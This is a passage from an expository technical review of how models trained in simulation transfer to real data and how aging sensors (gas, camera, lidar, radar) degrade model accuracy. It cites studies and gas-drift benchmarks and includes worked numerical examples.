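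Some models that control machines have also transferred well. Zhou and colleagues describe a controller for a fusion reactor that learned in a simulator and then handled complex tasks on the real machine. *MILER* (2026) trained a driving model in simulation and ran it on real vehicles. The model works from a labelled overhead map of the vehicle's surroundings instead of raw camera images. A separate perception system produces this map on the real vehicle, so the driving model doesn't have to handle the difference between simulated and real asphalt. In one test, a vehicle drove through a narrow gap, and in the next round a vehicle stopped because the gap had become too small. The approach still depends on the perception system, because the driving model can't respond to an obstacle that is missing from the map.

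### Domain randomization

Domain randomization means varying a simulator's settings widely during training so that real conditions fall within the range. Developers first list the settings that might differ from reality, such as the direction of the light, the texture of objects or the friction of the floor. They choose a range for each and draw new random values for every image or run. The model then trains on the results as usual. If ξ stands for the random settings, training looks for the parameters θ that minimize

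average over ξ and z of loss(f_θ(m̂(z, s₀; ξ)), y)

Here f_θ is the model, and the loss measures how far its answer is from the right answer y. As before, m̂ is the simulated measurement of a scene z by a sensor in condition s₀.

For example, if a simulator blurs pedestrians by random amounts, a model can no longer rely on their unnaturally sharp edges and does better by learning the shape of a person. If the range of blur is wide enough, it will include the blur of a real camera.

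In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World* (2017), Tobin and colleagues trained a detector to locate objects on a table for a robot, using only simulated images with random, deliberately unrealistic textures. It located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres, even with some clutter in view. The review *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* reports that several later studies found variety in synthetic images more helpful than realism.

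The method covers only what its developers choose to vary. The fruit simulator varied the lighting, the camera position, and the number, position and overlap of the fruits, but its list of random settings didn't include the surface of the fruit. Hutter-Mironovova lists surface texture among the differences between the simulated and real images. Similarly, randomizing the friction values would not have added the damper that was missing from the simulated kitchen drawer.

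Wider ranges also have drawbacks. A robot trained to walk on anything from ice to rubber may learn a slow, careful gait that suits neither very well. Each added setting also multiplies the number of combinations. Ten settings with ten values each have ten billion combinations, so a million simulated images would include only one in ten thousand of them.

### Fine-tuning on a few real samples

In fine-tuning, developers train a model on simulated data and then continue training it on a small set of real examples. They usually make small adjustments to the parameters and stop early, because a network with millions of parameters can easily memorize 50 photographs.

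*Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* gives a possible explanation for why 50 real images can correct a detector trained on thousands of synthetic ones. It cites work by Ljungqvist and colleagues, who found that detectors trained on real images differ from those trained on synthetic images mainly in their later layers. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later ones combine these into objects. If the early layers are already good enough, the real images only need to change how the later layers combine those patterns. The review still lists the large effect of small real samples as an open question.

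Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the simulation-trained TransFuser on 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 real frames. The average distance between its planned path and the human driver's path fell from 8.0 to 1.4 metres. Fine-tuning on 20,000 frames also closed 75% of the gap in how much successive plans disagreed.

But the first 1,000 real frames also made the model more fragile on altered images, even as its accuracy on ordinary ones improved. It reacted 2.4 times as strongly to darkened images as it had before fine-tuning, and 3.4 times as strongly to compressed ones. The reactions grew stronger in every city, and a gentler variant of the training still raised them by a factor of 1.6 to 2.0. Another driving model, ReCogDrive, showed no such jump, so the effect depends on the model and on the method of fine-tuning.

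ReCogDrive's reactions to altered images fell steadily, but this was partly because the fine-tuned model relied less on the camera. When Huang and colleagues replaced the camera image with plain grey, the model's plan changed less than it had before fine-tuning.

They also tested a full-size car on a 143-metre route with a right turn. A driving model called LTF completed all five of its trips. After they fine-tuned it on 2,667 local samples, its error on held-out recordings fell, but it drifted out of its lane on both of its trips. Two trips are very few, but they show that a model can score better on recordings yet drive worse.

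### Training on both kinds of data together

In joint training, a model learns from simulated and real examples at the same time. Developers can choose how much each kind counts:

total loss = (1 − w) × average simulated loss + w × average real loss

If every example counts equally, 50 real images among 1,000 simulated ones give a w of about 5%, and 50 among 5,000 give only 1%. The simulated images then largely determine what the model learns. Developers can raise w by repeating the real images, but with enough repetition the model starts to memorize them. In theory, the best w rises as real data accumulate, because biased simulated data add less when the real sample is large.

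Joint training keeps the simulated examples in use to the end, while fine-tuning drops them before the last stage, when the model may partly forget them. This probably gives joint training an advantage if the simulator supplied rare conditions that the real sample lacks, such as a child running into the road. The fruit study doesn't show which method is better, because its description of the combined training mentions both.

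Simulated data don't always help in joint training. In *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?*, Tao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict radio signal strength across a city area. They started with 64 accurate maps and added a set of 192 cruder ones that were easier to produce. Of the 196 such sets they tried, 123 reduced the average error. In another experiment, on scheduling data packets in a wireless network, extra simulated data helped in 99 of 200 cases.

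### Paired trials

Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that repeated runs of the same simulation can give different results, which complicates any measurement of the gap between simulated and real performance. The most direct way to measure the gap is to run matching trials in simulation and reality. If a model scores aᵢ in simulated scene i and bᵢ in its real counterpart, the average of aᵢ − bᵢ estimates the gap. Some scenes are harder than others, so without matching, a simulator could seem too easy merely because it contained more empty roads.

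In 2024, researchers at the Dutch institute TNO examined whether simulation can replace real tests. In *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*, Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues ran two vehicle detectors, one small and one large, on five recorded drives from the KITTI collection and on digital copies of the same drives. Both detectors had been trained on real photographs. In a crowded town scene, the larger detector scored 0.75 on the real version and 0.63 on the copy. On a forest road, it scored 0.86 on the real version and 0.88 on the copy. The forest road difference was statistically significant because the scene had hundreds of frames. This means the difference is likely to be real, but it doesn't show that 0.02 is big enough to matter.

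Part of the gap came from the labels. The people who labelled the real KITTI images left out some partly hidden cars, so finding one of these counted as a false detection. The simulator labelled every car automatically, including some that a person could hardly see. In the town scene, the larger detector made 3,028 false detections on the real images and 913 on the copies. It missed 345 vehicles in the real images and 1,681 in the copies. The copies also lacked some cars that were in the real scenes.

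Pairing can also help locate the cause of a gap. *MILER* compared two different vehicles, driving them first with their usual perception systems and then with identical maps of their surroundings. Any difference that remained had to come from the hardware, such as weight, steering or wheelbase.

For models that choose actions, researchers often measure the gap between simulation and reality as the difference in average reward. Engineers can't tell from this single number where the simulator is wrong. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) estimates the gap as a function of the machine's state and the command it receives. For example, a car model might be accurate at low speed but inaccurate in a fast turn. However, the method compares a simple model with a detailed simulator and assumes that the detailed simulator is close to reality.

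### Agreement in rankings

A simulator that gives inaccurate absolute scores can still be useful if it ranks models correctly, since a developer often just wants to choose the best one. The TNO results are encouraging because the larger detector beat the smaller one in every real scene and in every simulated counterpart.

With more items to rank, researchers can use Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n(n² − 1))

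Here n is the number of items ranked. A value of 1 means the two orders are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. For example, the smaller TNO detector's results on five KITTI scenes ranked, from best to worst, 18, 01, 20, 06, 02 on real images and 18, 06, 01, 20, 02 on the simulated copies. The squared rank differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. The easiest and hardest scenes were the same in both rankings, but scene 06 was second on the copies and fourth on real images.

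Models can also rank differently on real data than in simulation, so the one with the best simulated score may be the wrong choice. *What a Drop Reveals* (2026) trained models in simulation to estimate the material properties of soft objects from videos of them falling. With all three training seeds, one type of input, the paths of tracked points converted to three dimensions, gave the most accurate results in simulation and the least accurate on real videos.

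### Distance between features

Paired trials need labelled real data, which may not exist. A cheaper approach is to pass real and simulated images through a network, record the features it computes, and measure how far apart the two collections are. The Fréchet distance, a common choice, compares their averages μ and their spreads Σ:

distance = ‖μ_real − μ_sim‖² + trace(Σ_real + Σ_sim − 2(Σ_real Σ_sim)^½)

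The distance between the synthetic and real collections is zero if they have the same average and spread. Measuring it requires no labels, so it can't show whether a difference affects the model's answers. Odunlami and colleagues proved that a classifier can fail on real inputs even when they are very close to the synthetic ones by a standard measure.

In a small example from the TNO study, anyone using a simpler measure to choose the most trustworthy scenes would have chosen the wrong ones. Fokkinga and colleagues compared where in the image the smaller detector placed its boxes, using the largest difference between the two cumulative distributions. This distance was smallest for the motorway (0.17) and the crowded town (0.18), which had the largest differences in accuracy (0.11 and 0.15). On the forest road the distance was 0.42, but accuracy differed by only 0.03. However, the position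 of a box is just one feature, and labelling errors probably explain part of the accuracy gap.

### Why realistic images need not transfer

For another test, Fokkinga and colleagues built a simulation of a road junction in Eindhoven and compared it with footage from a fixed camera there. They found that it looked realistic to the human eye. The larger detector's scores were:

| Condition | Real | Simulated |
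|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Day, rain | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Night | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Night, rain | 0.61 | 0.59 |

On the real footage, darkness alone made little difference, but rain at night did. In the simulation, darkness alone caused a large drop in performance, and adding rain made no further difference. A developer relying on the simulation would have worked on darkness instead of rain. The researchers labelled only 60 real frames for each condition, so the exact figures are uncertain. The simulation also contained a higher share of trucks, which the detectors often missed, but most of the differences remained when they counted only cars.

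People can recognize what is in an image despite a little blur or a change in brightness, but a network may rely on those details, as the Breakout agent did. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* describes a difference that a network can detect but few people would notice. Synthetic images tend to vary less than real ones in their finest detail, probably because their textures are simpler. Adding random variation to this fine detail during training improved detection on real images.

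Unlike realism, which is a property of each image, coverage is a property of the whole collection. For example, a model trained only on a thousand perfectly realistic images of the same sunny street would learn nothing about snow.

Fokkinga and colleagues also looked for a way to validate a simulation without labelled real data. In one test, they checked whether a detector's confidence changed with distance in the same way in simulated and real data. The patterns mostly differed, even in some scenes where the scores were similar. The team concluded that nobody had yet found a way to validate simulated test data without real data.

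### Testing whether a synthetic data set helps

Since some real data are necessary, developers will want to use as few as possible. Tao and colleagues propose a statistical test for this. A developer trains one model on the available real data and another on the same data plus the synthetic set. Both models then answer the same new real examples, and for each example the developer calculates

δ = error of the first model − error of the second

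A positive δ means the synthetic data helped on that example. The test assumes that if the synthetic data are useless, δ is equally likely to be positive or negative, whatever its size.

Suppose five examples give differences of 3, 1, 2, 4 and 2. If the signs were random, there would be 32 equally likely combinations of plus and minus, and only the one with five pluses would give a total as high as 12. Useless data would therefore produce such a result with a chance of 1 in 32, or about 3%. With hundreds of examples there are too many combinations to list, so a program checks a random sample of them.

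An ordinary test of this kind requires the developer to fix the number of examples in advance. Anyone who keeps adding data and checking until the result looks good will eventually accept a useless data set by luck. Tao and colleagues avoid this problem with a betting scheme. A program starts with a stake of 1 and bets that a random combination of signs will give a lower total than the real one. The developer accepts the synthetic data if the stake reaches 10. The payoffs are fair, so if the data are useless, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 10 is at most 1 in 10, however often the developer checks. If the bets on a batch of examples go badly, the program abandons that batch early and carries the remaining stake to a larger, fresh one.

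In the packet-scheduling experiment, this test identified 66% of the useful synthetic sets after 16 real trials, while a betting test based on the average difference identified almost none. For the radio maps, it identified 57 of the 123 useful sets after 50 test maps. The false acceptance rate stayed below the 10% limit in all the experiments. However, the "real" data were themselves simulated, either by a formula or by a more detailed simulator, so the test still has to be tried on physical measurements.

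The test also assumes that synthetic data can't make a model worse on average. The crude radio maps and the fruit scores suggest this is not always true. If synthetic data does make the model worse on average, the 10% limit no longer strictly applies, although false acceptances remained rare in the experiments. The slower test based on the average difference doesn't need this assumption, but it needs a known upper limit on the error.

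A data set can also pass by one measure and fail by another. When Tao and colleagues judged the radio maps by how well they outlined the area with a usable signal, only 93 of the 196 sets helped, compared with 123 when they used average squared error. The guarantee also applies only to the two models tested, so a developer who accepts the synthetic data and then retrains with a new seed could still get a worse model.

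## What does wear do to a sensor's readings?

Training on real data avoids the simulation-to-reality gap, but the sensor that recorded the data will age. Sensor wear is a lasting physical change caused by age or use. It often leads to sensor drift, in which the readings slowly change even though the thing being measured has not.

### Wear and temporary impairment

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts the faults of cameras, lidar and radar into five groups by root cause. Hardware faults are damage or ageing inside the sensor. Environmental faults come from outside conditions such as fog or mud. Calibration faults are errors in the values that relate a sensor's output to the world, such as the direction it points. Software faults arise in the sensor's built-in programs. Synergistic faults combine several causes, as when moisture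 condenses in a cracked lens.

These groups are based on cause, which doesn't determine how long a fault lasts, so they don't separate wear from temporary impairment. The environmental group includes both fog, which clears by itself, and lasting damage such as salt corrosion of a sensor's seals. Mud on a lidar window is a temporary impairment if washing removes it, but any scratches the brush leaves are wear.

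Possenti and colleagues therefore also describe faults as permanent, intermittent or transient. They wrote software that adds 94 kinds of artificial fault to recorded data. A simulated lens crack keeps the same shape from frame to frame, while a passing disturbance gets a new random pattern each time. The software treats a deposit on the window like a crack, although in practice somebody may be able to clean it off.

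### Gas sensors

A metal-oxide gas sensor has a thin layer of a material such as tin oxide on a tiny heater. Gases that react on the surface change the layer's electrical resistance, and software converts the resistance into a concentration. The layer works only if air can reach it, so manufacturers can't seal it off from everything that might damage it.

Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues (2021), in *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations*, distinguish ageing, in which the sensor's surface slowly reorganizes, from poisoning, in which earlier gases or other contaminants bind to the surface and come off slowly or never. Heat contributes to ageing. According to Abbas, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing MEMS Gas Sensors Through Intelligent Sensing Architectures and Stability Enhancement Strategies*, long operation at high temperature makes the crystal grains in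 the sensing layer grow, which lowers its sensitivity, and repeated heating and cooling can crack or peel the layer. Air alone can also do damage. *Rational Design and Fabrication of MEMS Gas Sensors With Long‐Term Stability*, a review, describes hydrogen sensors with a palladium and nickel film that responded less well to hydrogen after part of the palladium oxidized in air.

Poisoning makes the surface less accessible to gases. *Self-Test Procedures for Gas Sensors Embedded in Microreactor Systems* notes that this is usually slow, but it can be quick. Rüffer, Hoehne and Bühler (2018), in *New Digital Metal-Oxide (MOx) Sensor Platform*, report on a commercial sensor that ran inside a mobile phone and regularly received a small dose of ethanol. Its response rose at first, dropped sharply within days, and was almost zero after two weeks. The likely cause was siloxanes, silicon compounds given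 off by cosmetics and plastics, including parts of the phone. They may leave a layer of silicon dioxide on the sensor. Two weeks is not a typical lifetime, because the inside of a phone is unusually harsh. Rüffer and colleagues also work for Sensirion, which sells a competing sensor designed to resist siloxanes.

Two sensors of the same age can therefore be in very different condition. According to *Autonomous Hazardous Gas Detection Systems*, another review, studies often model drift as a function of time and overlook the dose (concentration multiplied by duration). Dennler and colleagues found a pattern consistent with an effect of dose when they analysed 16 months of recordings from 72 sensors in a wind tunnel. The baseline, which is the reading before any gas is released, varied most near the tunnel's centre line, where they expected the most gas. Traces of gas from earlier trials might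 produce a similar pattern, although a fan ventilated the tunnel for two minutes before and after each trial.

Some drift in gas sensors comes from the weather rather than wear. *Meta-LSQ* (2026) uses data from a device that recorded pollution in a city for about a year beside a certified instrument. The curve that converts the device's readings into concentrations changed from week to week, partly with temperature and humidity. Weather-related changes like these can reverse when temperature and humidity return to earlier levels.

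### Cameras, lidar and radar

Grit and stones can scratch or crack a camera lens, which then scatters light across the image. Individual pixels stop responding and leave a fixed dark or bright dot. Possenti and colleagues note that a lidar's laser can permanently damage a camera's pixels, so one car's lidar could damage another car's camera.

Vibration also loosens mounts. Hodge and colleagues mention worn mounts that let a sensor shake, which would blur a camera's images. A mount that slips and then holds still may cause more trouble, because the images stay sharp and the fault is harder to notice. If a camera turns by one degree, an object 100 metres ahead appears about 1.7 metres (roughly half a lane) to one side of its true position.

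As a lidar ages, its lasers lose power, its light detectors become less sensitive or add false points, and wear in a rotating scanner can narrow the field of view. A failing seal lets in dust and moisture, which scatter light inside the housing. Deposits on the window block part of the view. When a laser weakens, the lidar misses faint echoes, starting with those from dark or distant objects. The measured distance to the objects it still detects doesn't change, because the echo takes the same time to return. The echo from a large surface weakens with the square of the distance, so a laser with 64% of its original power has about 80% of its original range, ignoring losses in the air. A lidar that once detected a wall at up to 200 metres would then detect it at up to 160.

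Most car radars have no moving parts, but their amplifiers weaken and individual antenna elements can fail. If a fraction f of the elements fails, the software by Possenti and colleagues lowers the antenna's gain by

−20 log₁₀(1 − f) decibels

Losing half the elements reduces the signal by 6 decibels, to a quarter of its power. Deposits on the radar's cover weaken it further. Possenti and colleagues found comparatively little research on radar hardware faults. They did not calibrate their severity levels against worn sensors, so the software can show which faults a model is sensitive to, but not how much a five-year-old radar will have degraded.

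Lidar and radar can lose calibration in the same way as cameras. Ageing or vibration can cause a gradual change, and a knock or a repair can cause an abrupt one. Many cars combine the outputs of several sensors. If one sensor has tilted, the combined picture may show the same pedestrian in two places even though each sensor appears to work well on its own.

### Gain, offset and noise

For a sensor that measures a single quantity, a simple formula describes much of this:

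x(t) = a(t)z + b(t) + e(t)

Here z is the true value, such as a temperature, and x(t) is the reading at time t. The gain, a, is how much the reading changes when the true value changes by one unit. The offset, b, is a fixed amount added to every reading, and e is random noise that averages zero. An ideal thermometer has a = 1, b = 0 and no noise. Wear can change the gain, the offset and the strength of the noise.

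A change in gain and a change in offset can cancel each other at one temperature. Suppose a worn thermometer has a gain of 0.95 and an offset of 1 degree. At 20 degrees it reads 0.95 × 20 + 1 = 20, which is correct, but at 80 degrees it reads 77. A technician who checked it only at 20 degrees would find nothing wrong. Readings at two known temperatures are enough to work out the gain and the offset, provided the noise is small.

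Changes in gain and offset affect a trained model differently. A lower gain makes the model underestimate large values most. If poisoning halves a gas sensor's gain, an alarm with a fixed threshold goes off only at twice the intended concentration. A change in offset moves every reading by the same amount, so the model is most likely to misclassify cases close to a decision boundary.

Wear can make a sensor's readings noisier, so they vary more in both directions. A model that learned to respond to small changes may then respond to random ones. Averaging can reduce this noise, and the average of 100 independent readings typically has a tenth of the noise of a single reading. But averaging doesn't remove a constant offset, so if a worn sensor's readings are off by 3 degrees, their average will be too.

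In service, z is unknown, so a lower reading could come from a worn thermometer or from a cooler machine. *Correcting Sensor-Induced Distribution Drift with Wasserstein Adversarial Learning* (2026) points out that engineers often have readings from before and after a sensor aged, but no way to match individual events between the two sets. It proposes searching for the physical changes in the sensor that would turn the old collection of readings into the new one. The result can be misleading if the events also changed between the two periods.

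### What the formula does not capture

The formula holds only if the reading still depends on the true value. A dead element returns the same number whatever is in front of it, so no correction can recover what it missed. One dead pixel among millions often does little harm, but a dead camera can do a lot. In *t-READi*, Hu, Qian and colleagues (2024) tested BEVFusion, a network that combines camera and lidar data, with every camera value replaced by zero. It performed more than 15% better with the camera data than without it.

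A sensor stuck on an old reading can be harder to recognize as faulty than one that returns nothing. Ageing timing circuits can stop a lidar's output, which Possenti and colleagues simulate by repeating the last good frame. Each repeated frame looks normal, but it still shows a pedestrian on the pavement after they have stepped into the road.

The formula also assumes that the sensor responds immediately. Rüffer and colleagues say that siloxanes make gas sensors respond much more slowly. *Model-derived conversion formula for real-time gas monitoring based on chemiresistive sensors* (2026) reports that aged sensors took much longer than new ones to recover after exposure to gas. Suppose a worn thermometer runs a minute and a half behind. If the machine heats up by 2 degrees a minute, the reading is 3 degrees too low. The error disappears once the temperature settles, so a test at a constant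 temperature would not reveal it.

Gas sensors have another complication because they respond to more than one gas. With two gases, the reading without noise is

x = a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + b

*Online gas classification at the edge* (2026) lists baseline drift, loss of sensitivity and changes in selectivity, which is how strongly a sensor responds to one gas compared with another. If the sensor's response to one gas weakens and its response to another does not, no single correction to the reading will work for every mixture. A model that identifies gases from the pattern across several sensors may then mistake one gas for another.

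### A temperature alarm

Suppose a machine must stop whenever its temperature is above 80 degrees, and its temperature is evenly spread between 60 and 90. Engineers train a model on readings from an accurate thermometer, and the model learns to raise an alarm when the reading exceeds 80. Some years later the thermometer reads 3 degrees low.

The alarm now goes off only when the true temperature exceeds 83. It should go off from 80 to 90, so the model misses 3 degrees out of 10, or 30% of the cases that need an alarm. The model's overall accuracy is still 90%, because it is right whenever the true temperature is below 80 or above 83.

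Each missed case produces a reading between 77 and 80. The training data included many such readings, and the right answer was always to keep the machine running. With the worn thermometer, the right answer for those readings is to stop the machine. P(y | x) has therefore changed, which is concept shift. P(x) has changed too, since the readings now run from 57 to 87 instead of from 60 to 90.

A program that checks whether readings stay within the range seen in training would flag the one reading in ten that is now below 60. But these readings occur when the machine is coolest, and the check would not flag any reading from the cases the alarm misses. If the machine never cooled below 63 degrees, all its readings would fall between 60 and 87, and the check would flag none of them.

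If the thermometer instead read 3 degrees high, the model would catch every case that needs an alarm, but it would stop the machine needlessly at true temperatures between 77 and 80, which is 15% of the time that the machine is safe. Noise causes both kinds of mistake. If each reading were equally likely to be 3 degrees too high or too low, the model would miss 15% of the cases that need an alarm and stop the machine in 7.5% of the safe ones. A reading of 79 could then come from a true temperature of 76 or 82, so no threshold could prevent every mistake.

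Sensor wear can change what a reading indicates, P(y | x), as well as the distribution of readings, P(x). *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) treats degraded camera images as covariate shift, a change in P(x), and acknowledges that its monitor gives no information about P(y | x) in that case. Treating wear this way is reasonable for a hazy lens, but less suitable for a camera that has turned on its mount. The images are as sharp as before, but a pedestrian at a given position in the image may now be in the car's path instead of on the pavement.

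### Replacing a worn sensor

A new thermometer would solve the problem in the example if the model had never changed. But suppose engineers had noticed the missed alarms and retrained the model on recent readings, using a separate, accurate thermometer for the right answers. The model would have learned to raise the alarm at a reading of 77, which is correct for the worn thermometer. Once a technician installed an accurate one, the model would stop the machine needlessly between 77 and 80 degrees.

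The result is more dangerous if the worn thermometer read 3 degrees high. The retrained model would then have a threshold of 83, and with an accurate replacement it would miss 30% of the cases that need an alarm. Recalibrating the worn thermometer can cause the same problem. If a technician corrects its readings by 3 degrees and the model already allows for those 3 degrees, the system corrects the error twice.

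Replacing a worn sensor also changes its readings much faster than wear does. If a thermometer drifts by 3 degrees over five years, its readings shift by about 0.05 degrees a month. A model that engineers update every month can adjust to that, but replacing the thermometer reverses all 3 degrees in an afternoon.

Readings from worn sensors can get into the training data without anybody deciding to retrain. The wind-tunnel recordings that Dennler and colleagues analysed were a common benchmark for gas-identification software and had been used in at least 17 publications. The original team had measured the gases in separate batches, sometimes weeks apart, while the sensors drifted, so each gas had its own baseline. Dennler and colleagues trained a classifier on the first tenth of a second of each recording, almost 20 seconds before any gas entered the tunnel, and it still identified the right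 gas out of ten 94.3% of the time.

Subtracting the starting value from each recording removes the offset at that moment, but the classifier still did clearly better than chance 5 seconds in, before the gas was released. The sensors also drifted within each recording, in a way that changed over the months. When Dennler and colleagues used only three gases measured close together in time, chose less affected sensors and subtracted the starting values, accuracy before the release was only slightly above chance. After the release, it rose to just over 60%, against 33% for guessing. Part of the drop from the near-perfect scores on the full data may be because the chosen sensors' position probably exposed them to less gas. A model that identifies gases by the sensors' baselines would have little useful information from a new set of sensors.

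Even a model trained on the original sensor when it was new may not suit the replacement. Abbas and colleagues list variation between individual sensors among the unsolved problems of small gas sensors, and say that publications still report too little about differences between production batches. New sensors can also change quickly. *Metal oxide semiconducting nanomaterials for air quality gas sensors* describes short-term drift in the first few days of operation, and *Model-derived conversion formula* says that a new sensing layer typically needs a few weeks to a few months before its baseline and sensitivity are stable. A technician who calibrates a new gas sensor on installation day may therefore have to recalibrate it a month later.

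## How much accuracy do models lose as sensors age?

The longest record of sensor aging comes from gas sensors. On one dataset recorded over three years, standard classifiers score at least 0.95 out of 1 in an ordinary test, but between 0.29 and 0.56 on gases recorded after all their training data. There is much less evidence for cameras.

### Three years of gas recordings

In 2012, Alexander Vergara and colleagues published the gas sensor array drift dataset, which contains 13,910 recordings made over 36 months. Each recording captures the response of 16 metal-oxide sensors to one of six gases (ammonia, acetaldehyde, acetone, ethylene, ethanol or toluene) in a small chamber, and the model has to identify the gas. The concentrations ran from 5 to 1,000 parts per million, according to *Assessing Machine Learning Approaches to Address IoT Sensor Drift* (2021), so a model can't rely on the strength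 of the response alone. Eight numbers describe each sensor's response, including its final level and how it rose and fell, so the model receives 128 numbers per recording.

The recordings form ten chronological batches. Dong, Li and Yajima (2026), in *Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing*, list the months each batch covers. Batches 1 and 2 come from the first ten months, batch 5 from month 16 and batch 10 from month 36.

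The simplest test is to train a model on one batch and test it on the others. Warner, Devaraj and Miikkulainen (2020) did this with a small neural network in *Using context to make gas classifiers robust to sensor drift*, repeating the training 30 times for each batch. Accuracy fell as the distance between the training and test batches grew.

Schaller, Kruse and colleagues (2025), in *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift*, measured the loss of accuracy for many types of model. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. A model's F1 score for ethanol combines the share of its "ethanol" answers that are right with the share of the ethanol recordings that it finds.

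The study used two tests. The first, ten-fold cross-validation, divided all the recordings at random into ten parts, trained the model on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. The second split the recordings by time. It trained the model on batches 1 to 5 (3,633 recordings from the first 16 months) and tested how well it identified the 10,277 recordings in batches 6 to 10.

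| Model | F1, random test | F1, later batches |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Support vector machine | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| Decision tree | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Vergara's 2012 method | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| AutoML-DC (Schaller and colleagues' method) | 0.99 | 0.76 |

Drift accounts for only part of the difference. The random test allows about 12,500 training recordings, more than three times as many as the test by time. Batches 3 to 5 also contain no toluene, so a model trained on the first five batches has examples of that gas only from the first ten months.

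The amount of data is probably not the main cause, however. In *On The Reliability Of Machine Learning Applications In Manufacturing Environments*, Jourdan, Sen and colleagues (2021) trained their models on an even smaller set, a random half of the recordings from months 1 to 10. Every model did much better on the other half than on recordings from the months that followed. The models' confidence roughly matched how often they were right on the early recordings, but from month 11 the gap between the two widened for every model. It widened least for the random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees.

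### What drift compensation recovers

Drift compensation is any method of keeping a model accurate while its sensors drift. Vergara's 2012 method trains a separate classifier on each batch of data and combines their predictions by vote. It weights each classifier's vote by its accuracy on the latest labelled batch, assuming the next batch will be similar.

Warner and colleagues compared this method with two neural networks, leaving out toluene because of the missing recordings. All three methods trained on every batch before the one being tested. The first network was an ordinary one trained on those batches together. The second, a context network, also processes labelled examples from the earlier batches in chronological order, one of each gas per batch. It condenses them into ten numbers that represent the state of the sensors, and uses these with the new reading to identify the gas. The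 table gives the percentage of gases each method identified correctly.

| Test batch | Months | Vergara's method | Ordinary network | Context network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11–13 | 69.8 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| 4 | 14–15 | 77.7 | 87.5 | 86.9 |
| 5 | 16 | 63.1 | 97.4 | 97.5 |
| 6 | 17–20 | 90.0 | 95.9 | 94.7 |
| 7 | 21 | 82.3 | 79.2 | 82.0 |
| 8 | 22–23 | 93.4 | 83.9 | 86.4 |
| 9 | 24, 30 | 79.4 | 89.6 | 93.9 |
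| 10 | 36 | 55.1 | 73.7 | 76.3 |
| Average | | 76.4 | 86.9 | 88.2 |

Replacing the older method with an ordinary network raised accuracy by about ten percentage points on average, and adding context raised it by another 1.3. Context helped mainly in the later batches, when the network had more history to learn from. Even with context, the network got almost one in four recordings wrong in month 36. That batch followed a five-month break, which Schaller and colleagues describe as a deliberate attempt to contaminate the sensors, so it may be a harsher test than three years of continuous use.

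Vergara's method averages 76% here but had an F1 score of only 0.29 in the earlier table. Fresh labels are probably the main reason, though the measures also differ and Warner and colleagues left out one gas. Their version could learn from every batch up to the one before the test, while the version in the earlier table learned nothing after month 16. Fresh labels are expensive in service because a skilled operator has to expose the sensors to known gases under controlled conditions. The context network's 88% therefore applies to a system that someone keeps recalibrating.

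Schaller and colleagues' method, AutoML-DC, needed no labels after month 16. It uses software that automatically tries many combinations of data preparation, model type and settings, starting from ones that worked well on earlier, unrelated datasets. The software then combines the best candidates in a weighted vote. It chose eight models, and five of them, all random forests, carried 85% of the weight. The method's F1 score was 0.76, compared with 0.60 for the best standard model, a convolutional network. Scores for individual gases ranged from 0.46 to 0.88.

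The researchers say the method learns the pattern of drift in the early batches and extends it to later ones. It might also just be better tuned. The score fell to 0.61 when they removed the automatic choice of data preparation and to 0.63 when they removed the head start from other datasets, and neither component models how the sensors change.

They also report a score of 0.96 after training on the first half of the data. The test set for that score had 727 recordings, almost exactly a fifth of the 3,633 in batches 1 to 5. The score may therefore come from a random split of the early recordings, which would make it little evidence of accuracy on later ones.

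Dong and colleagues let the model keep learning in service without any labels. After each reading, their network treats its highest-scoring answer as correct and adjusts itself to match. They found that it beat several other methods, including Vergara's, on the 36-month data. But they report each method's results only for the gas it identified best, and a method could do well on one gas while confusing the other five.

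### A benchmark that drift had corrupted

The wind-tunnel recordings in which a classifier could identify a gas before its release are a separate dataset that Vergara published with another team in 2013. It contains 18,000 recordings of ten gases, made over 16 months.

Dennler and colleagues discovered the problem from the file names, which include the time of each recording. The times showed that the original team had measured each gas many times in a row, although the published description could give the impression that it had released the gases in random order.

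A simple linear classifier trained on a random 80% of the recordings identified the gas in the other 20% with 94.3% accuracy before any gas entered the tunnel. Subtracting the starting value from each recording did not solve the problem, since accuracy still reached about 80% after 35 seconds, roughly when the gas was arriving at the sensors.

The data least affected by drift covered only methanol, ethylene and butanol. Even on these data, without the correction, the classifier was about 75% accurate before the gas was released and hardly more accurate afterwards, so the gas itself made almost no difference to the result. With the correction, accuracy started near chance and rose to slightly over 60% once the gas was in the tunnel.

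The 60% figure is the most credible of these, although the chosen sensors probably received less gas than others. It is far below the near-perfect scores on the full data, even though three gases should be easier to tell apart than ten. Dennler and colleagues also point out that researchers may have abandoned good methods because realistic scores on other datasets looked poor beside inflated scores on this benchmark.

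They could find the fault only because Vergara's team had published the raw signals and the recording times. *Detecting Gas Vapor Leaks Using Uncalibrated Sensors* (2019) notes that the 36-month dataset contains the 128 computed numbers but not the raw signals. Outsiders therefore can't run the same check on its sensor readings from before each gas arrived.

### Why a random split hides drift

A simple classifier stores all its training recordings and gives each new recording the label of the most similar stored one. If a program splits three years of recordings at random into training and test sets, the training set contains recordings from the same week as most test recordings, made when the sensors were in almost the same condition. The classifier finds one of these and copies its label. In service, it has no recordings from the same week to copy from, because all the stored ones are months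 or years old.

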